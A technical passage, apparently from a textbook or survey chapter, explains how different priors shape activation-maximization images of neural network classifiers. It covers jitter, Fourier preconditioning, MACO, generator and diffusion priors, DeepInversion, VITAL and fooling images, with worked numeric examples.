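Mike Tyka proposed bilateral filters for the same purpose in 2016. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, like a blur, but gives little weight to neighbours whose brightness is very different. *Feature Visualization* calls it slightly better than blurring because it preserves edges.

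Suppose we multiply each neighbour's usual weight by exp(−d²/2), where d is its difference in brightness from the pixel being blurred. Across the edge in the example, d is 3 and the factor is about 0.01. The pixel just before the edge then changes from 0 to 0.01, whereas the plain blur would change it to 0.75.

A bilateral filter treats small differences between neighbouring pixels as noise and large ones as structure, and either judgement can be wrong. It almost completely removes a faint checkerboard with values 0 and 0.3, and would do the same to faint fur or fabric. But it leaves the checkerboard with values 0 and 3 almost unchanged, because neighbouring pixels there differ by as much as the two sides of the edge. The filter therefore has to remove static while it is still faint, before the ascent makes the differences between pixels as large as those at an edge.

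### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

All the methods so far restrict how the image looks. Random transformations instead test how its effect on the network holds up. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, runs the result through the network, and uses the gradient to update the untransformed image. Over many steps, this approximates maximising

E_τ[a(τ(x))],

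the average response over the random transformations τ.

A prior that favours robustness to small movements assumes that a real feature still activates the unit after a slight shift. This is usually true for images, since a frog moved three pixels to the left is still a frog. A pattern that works only in exact alignment with the pixel grid loses its advantage. For example, shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares.

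Random shifts, usually called jitter, have the same effect as blurring the gradient for a unit that computes w·x, because averaging over shifts is the same as blurring the weights. In a deep network, jitter and blurring differ. If the layers detect an edge wherever it falls, the average response is highest for a sharp edge, so the prototype can stay sharp. This may explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi got larger and crisper structures for the "tree frog" class when they added jitter.

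*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* implements jitter by keeping a canvas of 272 by 272 pixels and optimising a random 227-by-227 region of it at each step, which gives 2116 possible positions. It found that the images were crisp but still had unnatural colours and repeated fragments that never formed a coherent whole. Jitter would not be expected to fix either problem, since shifting an image changes neither its colours nor the number of times a fragment appears in it.

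*Feature Visualization* combines several transformations at each step:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by up to 5 degrees.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Each range reflects an assumption about which changes should not matter to the class. Rotating most photographs by 5 degrees does not change their class, but a half-turn would make a handwritten 6 look like a 9. Larger ranges also suppress features the network has learned that depend on position or size, including faults that someone checking the network would want to find. If a network recognises a hospital by a small label in one corner of its scans, a large random shift often moves the label out of view or to a place where the network may not respond to it.

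Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that no number of transformations is enough for recent architectures.

### Searching over Fourier coefficients

The search can also adjust the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. Each wave has a coefficient, a complex number that gives its strength and position. *Feature Visualization* multiplies the coefficients by fixed factors that are larger for long waves, so that the image is

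x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z is the list of coefficients under optimisation, w holds the factors, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves. The factors match the typical spectrum of photographs, in which long waves are much stronger than short ones. *Feature Visualization* also removes the correlation between the colour channels, using the correlation measured in the training set.

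This changes nothing about which images score highest. As long as no factor is zero, every image still corresponds to some z, and its activation is the same as before. Only the path of the search changes. If g_f is the gradient with respect to a wave of frequency f in the image, a gradient step changes its coefficient by ε w_f g_f. Since the image contains w_f times that coefficient, the wave itself changes by

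ε w_f² g_f.

If w_f is proportional to 1/f, a wave that completes one cycle across the image grows 10,000 times as fast as one that completes 100, given the same gradient. With an optimiser such as Adam, which evens out the coefficients' step sizes, the ratio is closer to 100. This technique is called preconditioning in optimisation, and blurring the gradient is another example of it.

Most of the effect comes from the scaling factors. The Fourier transform by itself only rotates the coordinates, so plain gradient ascent on the Fourier coefficients would pass through the same images as plain ascent on the pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi report less high-frequency noise and more natural pictures, but the formula they give, x = F⁻¹(z), has no scaling factors. If their program uses the formula as it stands, the improvement must come from the starting values or from an optimiser that scales each coefficient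 separately.

A change of path still acts as a prior because the search stops before it converges. This is easy to prove for a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If we start from a blank image and take T steps of size ε, each wave reaches a strength of εT w_f² g_f. We would obtain exactly this image by maximising

g·x − λ Σ_f |x_f|²/w_f², with λ = 1/(2εT).

The sum is a squared-norm penalty that is strongest at short wavelengths. Stopping early is therefore equivalent to penalising fine detail. Each further step weakens this prior, and doubling the number of steps halves its weight.

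Deep networks add another effect, because their activation has many separate peaks, and a search that moves quickly along the long waves can climb a different peak from one that moves at equal speed in all directions. *Feature Visualization* leaves open which effect matters more. Its pictures came from 2560 steps, and the activation kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was moving slowly rather than towards a different peak. But with every other prior switched off, the method still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Either way, the finished picture favours coarse structure, and a genuine fine texture may be missing because the search stopped too soon.

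### MACO

This method only delays fine detail. Fel and colleagues found that in recent networks the detail eventually appears and spoils the image. Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), prevents this by fixing the magnitude of each spatial frequency in advance.

MACO relies on the two parts of a Fourier coefficient. Its magnitude r gives the strength of the wave, and its phase φ gives the position of the crests. Together they make up the coefficient as r e^{iφ}. Many waves whose crests and troughs line up can form a sharp edge, while the same waves with random phases look like clouds. The procedure is as follows:

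1. Compute the magnitude of every wave in each image of a large natural collection such as ImageNet, and average over the images. This gives the fixed magnitudes r. The program needs to do this only once.
2. Choose starting values for the phases φ.
3. Build the image x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}).
4. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel, then cut out a random region, on average 25 per cent of the image, and resize it.
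5. Run the result through the network, backpropagate the activation to the phases, and adjust only those.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for 256 steps in the reported experiments.

The objective is still the average activation under random transformations, but the search now has half as many numbers to adjust and cannot strengthen any wave.

A high enough activation can always outweigh a penalty, even if the image is unnatural. If a burst of static raises the logit by 10 and the penalty by 8, the search will add it. A larger λ would prevent this, but the right λ depends on the scale of the logits, which differs between networks. MACO doesn't allow extra static, however much it would raise the activation, and has no λ to choose.

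Fixing the magnitudes also makes two of the earlier priors redundant. The sum of squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes, and so does the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, if we treat opposite borders of the image as adjacent. Every image MACO can produce therefore has the same squared norm and the same total variation in its squared form, so a penalty on either would have no effect.

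A constraint also does more harm if it is wrong. Photographs differ in their spectra; gravel, for example, has far more fine detail than fog. MACO gives both classes the same average spectrum, which may suit neither. The researcher still has to choose the image collection, the crop size and the amount of noise. For X-rays or microscope slides, the average spectrum of ordinary photographs would be a poor choice.

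The method uses crops and noise because natural magnitudes alone do not make an image natural. The search can still adjust the phases to arrange the fine waves into a pattern that only the network responds to, though the waves can be no stronger than in the average photograph. Noise masks such a pattern if it is faint enough. With crops, the unit must respond to whichever quarter of the picture the network receives. That probably favours pictures that repeat the same parts throughout, and this repetition tells us little about how many of those parts a real object has.

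Since the total contrast is fixed, the search cannot leave the background blank either. After the search, Fel and colleagues average the pixel gradients from all the steps and use the result as a transparency mask, which fades the areas that the search changed least. The clipping used by Yosinski and colleagues serves the same purpose during the search.

Fel and colleagues justify the free phase and fixed magnitude by citing research on human vision. In a 1981 demonstration, Oppenheim and Lim swapped the magnitudes of two images, and each result was recognisable as the image that had supplied the phase. But the literature is not unanimous. Guyader and colleagues (2004), whom Fel and colleagues cite in support, describe rapid scene categorisation in their title as "an amplitude-based process", where amplitude means magnitude.

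Evidence about networks is more relevant, because a prototype concerns what a network responds to. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) performs a similar exchange on the internal activations of image classifiers. The classifiers mostly predicted the class of the image that supplied the phase, and randomising the phase reduced accuracy to chance. This supports MACO's premise only indirectly, because MACO fixes the magnitudes of the input, not those of the internal layers. The exchange also used real images, so it does not show whether an unusual magnitude in the input could cause a fault.

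Fel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative about the network, including about spurious features. Suppose that many training photographs of one class carried a faint, regular watermark and that the network learned to respond to it. An unconstrained search could strengthen the watermark until it was obvious. MACO can show it only at the average strength of the watermark's frequencies in natural images, so a viewer might easily overlook it. MACO is therefore better suited to showing what a network has learned about the visible shape of a class than to finding faults of this kind.

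### Priors for one kind of image

Total variation and jitter encode no assumptions about what a photograph shows. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* used them with some success on everyday objects. On a canvas 3.5 times the usual width and height, activation maximization produced images of lemons and screws from several angles on a grey background. The same approach failed on chest X-rays. One network distinguished male from female patients with 96 per cent accuracy, but its prototypes were unreadable.

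Chest X-rays all have much the same layout, and the thesis tried to make use of such regularities with four further penalties, including these three:

- The symmetry penalty is the squared difference between the left half of the image and the mirrored right half.
- The histogram penalty measures how far the distribution of brightness departs from that of an average chest X-ray.
- The noise penalty compares the mean and the variance of the brightness in each 5-by-5 window, because the two are equal in the random noise that X-ray photons produce.

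Adding the penalties did not make the method work. One possible reason is that the mean and variance are equal for photon counts, but generally not for pixel values rescaled to a range of 0 to 255, like those in the thesis's training images.

The symmetry penalty is also a problem for anyone studying disease. A healthy chest is roughly symmetrical, apart from the heart, but pneumonia often affects only one lung. The penalty would push the search to remove the signs of pneumonia or copy them to the other lung. If they were copied, a doctor might conclude that the network had learned to look for disease in both lungs.

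## Choosing a prior learned from data

To design each penalty for chest X-rays, someone had to work out what such images have in common and express it as a formula. A model fitted to examples can pick up regularities that nobody has written down, such as the usual curve of a rib or the way a dog's legs join its body. But the prototype then also depends on those examples and any labels or captions that came with them, so a researcher choosing a learned prior needs to know what information the prior adds from outside the network.

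### Density models

The Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine from the comparison on handwritten digits rewards an image for containing patterns w_j that the machine learned from data. Adding the gradient of its log-density to the gradient of the network's response gives the update

x ← x + ε(∂log p(c | x)/∂x + Σ_j s_j w_j − 2λx),

where s_j = 1/(1 + exp(−w_j·x − b_j)) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how clearly the image already contains pattern j. If w_j·x + b_j is −4, s_j is about 0.02, and if it is 4, s_j is about 0.98. The prior therefore strengthens a pattern that is already visible about 55 times as fast as one that isn't. A few pixels that raise the class score can be enough for the machine to complete a whole stroke, including parts of it to which the network doesn't respond.

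For photographs, Montavon and colleagues recommend more complex models, such as networks that model an image one pixel at a time. They also warn that an accurate density can be hard to learn and to maximise.

The search never uses the value of log p(x), only its gradient, and a denoising autoencoder can supply that without a formula for the density. To fit one, a researcher adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to real images and trains a network R to restore the originals. The difference between the network's output and its input then approximates the gradient:

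∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

We can check this on single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, for which the correct gradient is −x. If the added noise has variance 0.01, the best guess at the original is x/1.01. The correction R(x) − x is then about −0.0099x, and dividing it by 0.01 gives about −0.99x. This is the gradient for the noisy data, which has variance 1.01 instead of 1, so the error disappears as the noise shrinks.

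With the constant σ² absorbed into the step size, the update is

x ← x + ε₁(R(x) − x) + ε₂ ∂log p(c | x)/∂x.

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues tried an autoencoder as a prior on the pixels of photographs, using noise of 25.6 brightness levels, about a tenth of the full range. It modelled photographs poorly, and the search moved very slowly from one kind of picture to another.

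Neither kind of density model needs labels. Both are fitted to images from outside the network, but they contain nothing that identifies one class as the target.

### Searching over the codes of a generator

A generator G turns a code z, a short list of numbers, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over codes instead of pixels. Montavon and colleagues write the objective as

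max_z log p(c | G(z)) − λ‖z‖².

The original version maximised the logit and penalised the norm itself, not its square, with a weight of 0.005. The search runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting code z.
2. Run it through the generator to obtain the image G(z).
3. Run that image through the network and read off log p(c | G(z)).
4. Backpropagate through the network to the pixels, and on through the generator to the code.
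5. Replace z by z + ε(∂log p(c | G(z))/∂z − 2λz).
6. Return to step 2, and display G(z) at the end.

The weights of both networks stay fixed. Even when λ is zero, the optimisation cannot produce static that would raise the logit unless some code generates it.

The generator in these experiments had learned to reverse CaffeNet, the default network under study. CaffeNet's sixth layer reduces a photograph to 4096 numbers, and the generator was trained to rebuild the photograph from them. The rebuilt image had to be close to the original in its pixels and in the features CaffeNet computed from it. It also had to be classified as real by a discriminator, a second network trained at the same time to tell rebuilt images from photographs. The information that the prior adds from outside CaffeNet therefore comes from the ImageNet photographs. The generator's training used no class labels directly,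 but CaffeNet had learned its features from labels, so the 4096 numbers already describe images in terms useful for telling the classes apart.

The layer that supplies the codes also affects the picture. Codes from CaffeNet's earlier, convolutional layers led to highly repeated fragments, while codes from the later, fully connected layers gave coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in an early code represents only a small area, so the search has to adjust each area separately and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. If so, some of the global structure in these prototypes depends on the choice of code. However, units trained on cut-up photographs produced cut-up objects, so the generator does not impose a coherent layout on every class.

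The same generator worked for a network trained to recognise places, and produced ballrooms and jail cells although ImageNet has no such classes. It did less well for GoogLeNet and ResNet, two deeper classifiers with different architectures, even though both had learned from ImageNet. The codes may suit CaffeNet's own features best, or the gradient may weaken as it passes through a deeper network. A blurry prototype made by pairing this generator with a different classifier is therefore poor evidence that the classifier has learned little detail about the class.

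### Likely codes and likely images

Many generators learn to turn codes drawn from a standard Gaussian into realistic images. For these, −‖z‖²/2 is the log-density of the code, up to a constant, and the penalty in the objective favours likely codes. Montavon and colleagues caution that likely codes need not map to regions where real data are dense. In one dimension, the two densities are related by

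p(G(z)) = q(z)/|G′(z)|,

where q is the density of the codes and G′(z) measures how far apart the generator spreads neighbouring codes. A likely code gives an unlikely input if the generator spreads the codes widely around it.

The earlier example with one number per input shows how much this matters. Class A is centred on +2 and class B on −2, both with variance 1. Suppose a perfect generator turns standard Gaussian codes into exactly this mixture, with larger codes giving larger inputs. Half the codes are negative and half the data are negative, so the most likely code, 0, becomes the input 0, in the gap between the classes. The generator stretches distances between codes by a factor of 7.4 there, compared with 1.6 near the centre of A, so the density at the centre of A is 3.7 times as high as in the gap, even though its code, 0.67, is less likely than 0.

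Maximising log p(A | G(z)) − z²/2 puts the prototype at about 1.02, whereas adding the true log-density of the inputs instead of the code penalty put it at 2.00. About 84 per cent of the members of A have values above 1.02. The code penalty causes this, not an error in the generator or the network. It pulls the prototype towards the middle of all the data, much as the single Gaussian did when it put the prototype at 0.80. Photographs have no simple correction, because the images that a code of 4096 numbers can produce lie on a surface of at most 4096 dimensions in a space of 154,587.

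The 2016 generator did not come with a density for its codes. Nguyen and colleagues improved the pictures substantially by clipping each number in the code to a range between zero and three standard deviations, estimated from the codes of real photographs. This keeps each number plausible but doesn't restrict how the numbers combine, so a code can contain ordinary values for a beak and for a wheel that never occur together in a photograph.

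### Sampling with Plug and Play networks

The 2016 method kept returning almost the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different starting codes led to close-ups of a single plant against a green background. They resembled the nine training photographs that activate the unit most, while random photographs of cardoons varied much more. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the search for a maximum with a procedure based on Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient of a log-density and adds random noise at every step. Their update for a code is

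z ← z + ε₁(R(z) − z) + ε₂ ∂log p(c | G(z))/∂z + ε₃n,

where n is a list of standard Gaussian random numbers. The ε₁ term moves the code towards those of images in general, the ε₂ term raises the probability of the class, and the ε₃ term is there to vary the result.

They first took R to be a separate denoising autoencoder fitted to codes, but the pictures were no better than those of 2016. The version that worked uses the generator and the encoder it had learned to reverse:

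R(z) = E(G(z)).

The generator turns the code into a picture, the encoder extracts a new code from the picture, and the term moves the old code a little towards the new one. If the code is plausible, the two codes are close and the term has little effect. If the code combines features that the generator cannot draw together, the picture loses some of them, and moving towards the new code steers the search away from that combination. The term adds no further data because it uses only what the generator and encoder already contain.

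The best images came from ε₂ = 1, the tiny ε₁ given earlier, and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Standard Langevin sampling multiplies both gradient terms by the same ε and adds noise with a standard deviation of √(2ε), or about 1.4 for ε = 1. Noise of 10⁻¹⁷ is negligible, so the procedure is much closer to gradient ascent than to sampling from p(x | c). Nguyen and colleagues kept the noise this small because larger amounts often made the images worse, and they attribute the greater variety to the learned prior on the codes.

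The resulting set can still show features that a single prototype would miss. The set for an internal unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector contained human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house. But the proportions in a set mean little. If a third of the cardoon pictures contain two flowers, it does not follow that a third of real cardoon photographs do, or that the network gives two flowers any particular importance.

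The sampler is limited by what the generator can produce. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with an image-captioning network, image generation often failed for "people" and "giraffe", which are not categories in the generator's training set. If the same failure occurred with a classifier that has a giraffe class, we could infer little about the classifier, because the generator could be the cause.

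### Diffusion models

A diffusion model extends the denoising autoencoder to many noise levels. It forms the broad layout of an image while the noise is strong and the fine detail once the noise is weak. The simplest way to steer it with a classifier is to add the gradient of log p(c | x) to each denoising step, as in the Plug and Play update. However, the early steps would then depend on how the classifier responds to very noisy images, which most classifiers aren't trained on.

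Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, avoid this by applying the classifier only to the finished picture. They use Stable Diffusion, a public model that learned to draw pictures from a large collection of images with captions. Its denoising can run without any randomness after the starting noise, so the finished picture x is a fixed function of that noise z_T, the text conditioning C_t at each step t, and a vector N_t that stands in for an empty prompt. For a unit with activation a, the objective is

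max a(x(z_T, C_1, …, C_T, N_1, …, N_T)),

with the maximum taken over everything in the inner brackets. One update of the starting noise is

z_T ← z_T + ε ∂a/∂z_T,

and the text vectors change in the same way. The gradient has to pass back through the classifier and every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them as it needs them.

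Because each step has its own text vector, the search can reach pictures that no single written prompt would produce, though only ones Stable Diffusion can draw. Stable Diffusion also adds outside knowledge of objects' names as well as their appearance. To compare two classifiers, Augustin and colleagues start from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, so Stable Diffusion draws the class before either classifier has any influence. If an ordinary prototype were started this way, a recognisable goblet in the final image could be left over from the prompt.

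Their comparison is less exposed to the problem. They maximise

p_f(c | x) − p_g(c | x),

the difference between the probabilities that classifiers f and g give to the class, and show the starting picture alongside the result. What changed between the two pictures is due to the search. With "waffle iron" as the class, the picture changed into plain waffles. The classifier that still answered "waffle iron" was based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names. The same classifier also took a spoon on a wooden table for a "wooden spoon".

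Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs of waffles and of spoons on wooden tables, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. In the one-dimensional example, experts close to the data hid a fault that lay where there were almost no data. CLIP's mistakes, however, occur on ordinary photographs, so a prior fitted to photographs does little to keep the search away from them.

### Searching over words

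Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to pictures that Stable Diffusion draws from a short prompt made of real words. An earlier method, DiffExplainer, had optimised the prompt as a list of continuous vectors, which usually correspond to no words at all. DEXTER works as follows:

1. Write a prompt with a fixed beginning and one or more blanks.
2. Put a list of adjustable vectors v in front of it, and let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, fill in the blanks.
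3. Convert the chosen words from BERT's vocabulary to CLIP's, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses.
4. Generate a picture and run it through the classifier.
5. Backpropagate from the class probability to v, and change only v.

Choosing a word is normally a yes-or-no decision with no gradient. DEXTER uses an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax, which selects one word but still lets the gradient pass. Even so, the gradient that reached v was often too small for the search to progress, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a term that skips the image part. The loss for a class unit is

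L = −log p(c | x) − Σ_i log b_i(y_i),

and the update is v ← v − ε ∂L/∂v. Here b_i(y) is the probability that BERT gives to word y in blank i, and y_i is the best word found for that blank so far. The program judges each word by its average result over all the times it has appeared, so that one lucky picture cannot make a poor word the target.

A prompt made of words is easy to read, and it may name a background or an object that the classifier associates with the class. But words are a coarse way to describe an image. If the search produces the prompt "zebra", Stable Diffusion draws the head, the legs and the savannah along with the stripes, even if the classifier responds only to stripes. There may also be no word for a flaw that depends on a faint texture.

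Carnemolla and colleagues call the method "data-free" because it uses neither the classifier's training images nor their labels. But its pictures also depend on what BERT, CLIP and Stable Diffusion learned from very large collections of text and images. If a radiologist used the method on a scan classifier, the pictures would reflect how Stable Diffusion draws scans, and could look very different from the hospital's own scans.

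### Statistics stored in the network

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) obtains a learned prior without a second network. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (the output of one feature detector across the whole image) using its average and variance. During training, these layers keep a running record of both. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has 26,560 such channels, so it stores 53,120 numbers that summarise its training data.

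Their method, DeepInversion, optimises a batch of images at once and compares the batch's statistics with the stored ones. The objective is

J(x) = log p(c | x) − α_f Σ_l (‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖v_l(x) − u_l‖) − (total variation and norm penalties),

where μ_l(x) and v_l(x) are the averages and variances of the channels in layer l over the generated batch, and m_l and u_l are the stored values. Each image in the batch has its own target class c, and the log-probabilities add up. The update is x ← x + ε ∂J/∂x for all the pixels in the batch. If a channel is on average more active than it was during training, the added term lowers its activity, and if it is less active, the term raises it.

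Yin and colleagues' method uses only information already in the trained network. They therefore also describe it as data-free, and the label is more justified here than for DEXTER, although the stored statistics do come from the training images. These statistics are averages over all the classes together, so they contain no picture of any one class. Because the method relies on them, it works only on networks with batch normalisation, which excludes most vision transformers.

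Because the stored averages cover all the classes, the penalty can weaken features that are specific to one class. Suppose a channel that detects stripes has an average activation of 0.1 over the training set and 0.9 on zebras. A batch of only zebras should average near 0.9, but the penalty pulls it towards 0.1. A large batch of mixed classes can match the stored average without weakening the zebra's stripes, but a single zebra image cannot.

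Yin and colleagues wanted images for training a new network, called a student, rather than for people to inspect. On CIFAR-10, a student trained only on DeepInversion images classified real images with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 37 per cent when the training images were made using only total variation and the norm penalty. The original network's accuracy was 92 per cent. The stored statistics clearly carry a lot of useful information about the data. However, Yin and colleagues tuned the regularisation weights for the student's accuracy, and images that are good for training another network need not single out the features the original network relies on.

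### Matching activations to reference images

A channel's average and variance describe its activations completely only if the activations follow a Gaussian, as Yin and colleagues assume. *VITAL* rejects this assumption and compares the full distributions. It also drops the term that maximises the unit's activation. The aim is an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of real reference images.

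The comparison uses a technique called sort-matching. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations are (1, 0, 8, 0) for one reference image and (3, 4, 0, 2) for another. Sorting each list gives (0, 0, 1, 8) and (0, 2, 3, 4), and averaging the sorted lists gives the target values (0, 1, 2, 6). The program assigns the largest target value to the position where the generated image has its largest activation, the next largest to the next, and so on. If the generated image has activations (5, 2, 6, 3), its targets are therefore (2, 0, 6, 1).

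| Position | Generated activation | Target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The loss for this channel is the average squared difference, (9 + 4 + 0 + 4)/4 = 4.25. Its gradient leaves the strongest response alone and lowers the other three. The image had the channel's feature almost everywhere, while the references have it strongly in one place, so the update removes the repeats. The full method adds up such losses over channels and layers to obtain L_match, adds the usual small penalties, and changes the image by

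x ← x − ε ∂(L_match + α_TV L_TV + α_2‖x‖)/∂x.

DeepInversion would be less sensitive to this kind of repetition. The target values 0, 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 2.25 and a variance of about 5.2. The values 0, 0, 4.5 and 4.5 have the same mean and a variance of about 5.1, although they contain two equally strong responses instead of one strong response. Sort-matching the second set to the target gives a loss of about 2.4.

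Sorting also discards the positions of activations, so a channel that detects eyes contributes the same loss whether the eyes are side by side or at opposite corners. Only channels that respond to larger arrangements can keep the parts of a face in place. *VITAL* reports that its matching loses local detail and can produce unrealistic structures, as in its picture of a Persian cat. Averaging the references can also produce a moderate target response that occurs in none of them. If half have the sorted activations (0, 0, 0, 8) and the other half have only zeros, the target is (0, 0, 0, 4).

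### References that contain the answer

For a class unit, *VITAL* uses 50 random training images of that class as references, so the prior already contains information about what the class looks like. For example, a picture that matches the activations of 50 tiger photographs will look like a tiger if those activations contain enough information about the photographs.

In the default version for classes, *VITAL*'s loss compares activations in earlier layers and includes neither the class logit nor the weights leading to it. If we replaced those weights with random numbers, the classifier would no longer recognise tigers, but the method would produce the same picture of a tiger. The class's photographs make it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the prior, an objection that *VITAL* repeats against generators.

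These pictures can still show what the earlier layers preserve about typical members of the class. If those layers had lost all information about colour, matching their activations would not restore it. But the pictures don't reliably show which features the class output depends on. In the skin lesion classifier's training data, for example, photographs of malignant lesions often include a ruler. The references therefore contain both lesions and rulers, and both can appear in the picture whether the "malignant" output depends on one, the other or both.

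For units inside the network, the references are the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. These are at least selected by the unit's own activation, but a patch showing a bird's beak may also show the grass behind it. *VITAL* reduces the influence of such background by multiplying every activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the unit under study. It computes relevance by starting with the unit's output and dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total the same. For example, an activation of 6 in a grass channel gives a target value of 0 if its relevance is 0, while the same activation in an ear channel gives a target of 3 if its relevance is 0.5.

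The weighting can also be applied to class units, which brings the last layer back into the calculation. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores, and left out most of the rest of the mushroom seen in the unweighted picture. *VITAL* describes this as a trade-off between how easily people understand the pictures and how faithfully the pictures reflect the network's reasoning. The standard class pictures are unweighted, so a stem in the standard agaric picture is not evidence that the classifier uses stems.

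## Recognising a prior that is too weak

When the prior is too weak, the network alone determines the picture, and the search ends wherever the activation is highest, even if the result barely resembles a real input. A prior built from photographs of tigers has the opposite problem, because it produces a tiger whatever the classifier has learned. The usual signs of a weak prior are static, grids, repeated parts, garish colours and large areas of grey. These signs have different causes and call for different changes to the prior. Some may reflect something that the network uses, in which case removing them would lose information.

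### Unrecognisable images classified with near certainty

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would assign to each class with high confidence. They had hoped the images would be recognisable. Most of their experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It stores the best image so far for each class, changes one of them at random, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the new version scores higher.

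LeNet is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, it took fewer than 50 generations to find static for each of the ten digits that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59 per cent, although 45 of the 1000 classes had an image with 99 per cent or more. Nguyen and his co-authors then switched to an encoding that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median rose to 88.11 per cent in 5000 generations, slightly above the 86.7 per cent median for real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

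High confidence is therefore no evidence that a prior is strong enough. The absence of static is no evidence either, because the second encoding was a prior that excluded static, and people still could not recognise most of the results. Once they knew the label, they could often see the connection, such as the orange on blue in the "starfish" or the red stitching on white in the "baseball". Anyone who judges a prototype with the class name in view will probably overestimate how recognisable it is.

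Gradient ascent gave similar results. Starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise, it produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. Shrinking the pixel values by 1 per cent at each step made the images easier to recognise and lowered the average confidence to 98.6 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to classifiers assigning each class a region that can be far larger than the part real images occupy. They tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. With LeNet, evolution still found new fooling images after 15 rounds, with a median confidence of 99.15 per cent. With AlexNet, the median fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent after one round. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same encoding into the extra class, so it had mainly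 learned to detect the encoding.

### Grids and fine static

*Feature Visualization* traces part of the high-frequency pattern to layers that skip positions, such as strided convolutions and pooling, though it says that nobody fully understands the pattern. If a layer reads three neighbouring pixels and then moves on by two, its first output uses pixels 1, 2 and 3, its second uses pixels 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Pixels 3, 5 and 7 each feed two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 feed only one. If all the weights and outputs count equally, the gradient from pixel 2 onwards is 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions its values are 4, 2 and 1, and every step of the ascent adds this grid to the picture. The grid repeats every two pixels, or every four if two such layers follow each other, so its spacing is a clue to which layers produced it.

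The update rule can make the static worse. *Feature Visualization* notes that high frequencies increase when each step moves every pixel by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) suggests that limiting the activation would not be enough to prevent noise. It searches for images whose activations in one layer point in the same direction as a "concept vector", which represents a concept such as "car". The objective is cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1 and does not reward ever larger activations. Without regularisation, the search still often produced high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples (inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them).

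Fine grain that is easy to overlook in a small picture shows up in the Fourier spectrum. Fel and colleagues made ten prototypes for each of the 1000 ImageNet classes by maximising the logits of a vision transformer with the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization*. They averaged the magnitude of each frequency over all 10,000 prototypes and compared it with the average over the ImageNet training images. The prototypes had much more energy at high frequencies. The comparison is visual, with no summary number, and the average does not show how many prototypes had this excess.

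Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in LeNet or VGG, an older image classifier. A prior that is strong enough for one network can therefore be too weak for another, so copying settings between networks is risky. Fel and colleagues suggest that boosting the long waves may stop working in very deep networks. But a vision transformer differs from VGG in much more than depth, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The spectrum also cannot be used to judge MACO's own pictures, because they have the average natural spectrum by construction.

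The same noise appears in searches outside ordinary classifiers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside diffusion models and uses four techniques to reduce high frequencies. Because it searches over compressed codes, it also needs two penalties to stop the decoder from producing values outside the normal range.

### Repeated parts, odd colours and grey pictures

Many of the fooling images repeated one motif across the picture. Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to test whether they mattered. In many images the network's confidence fell slightly, so extra copies do raise it.

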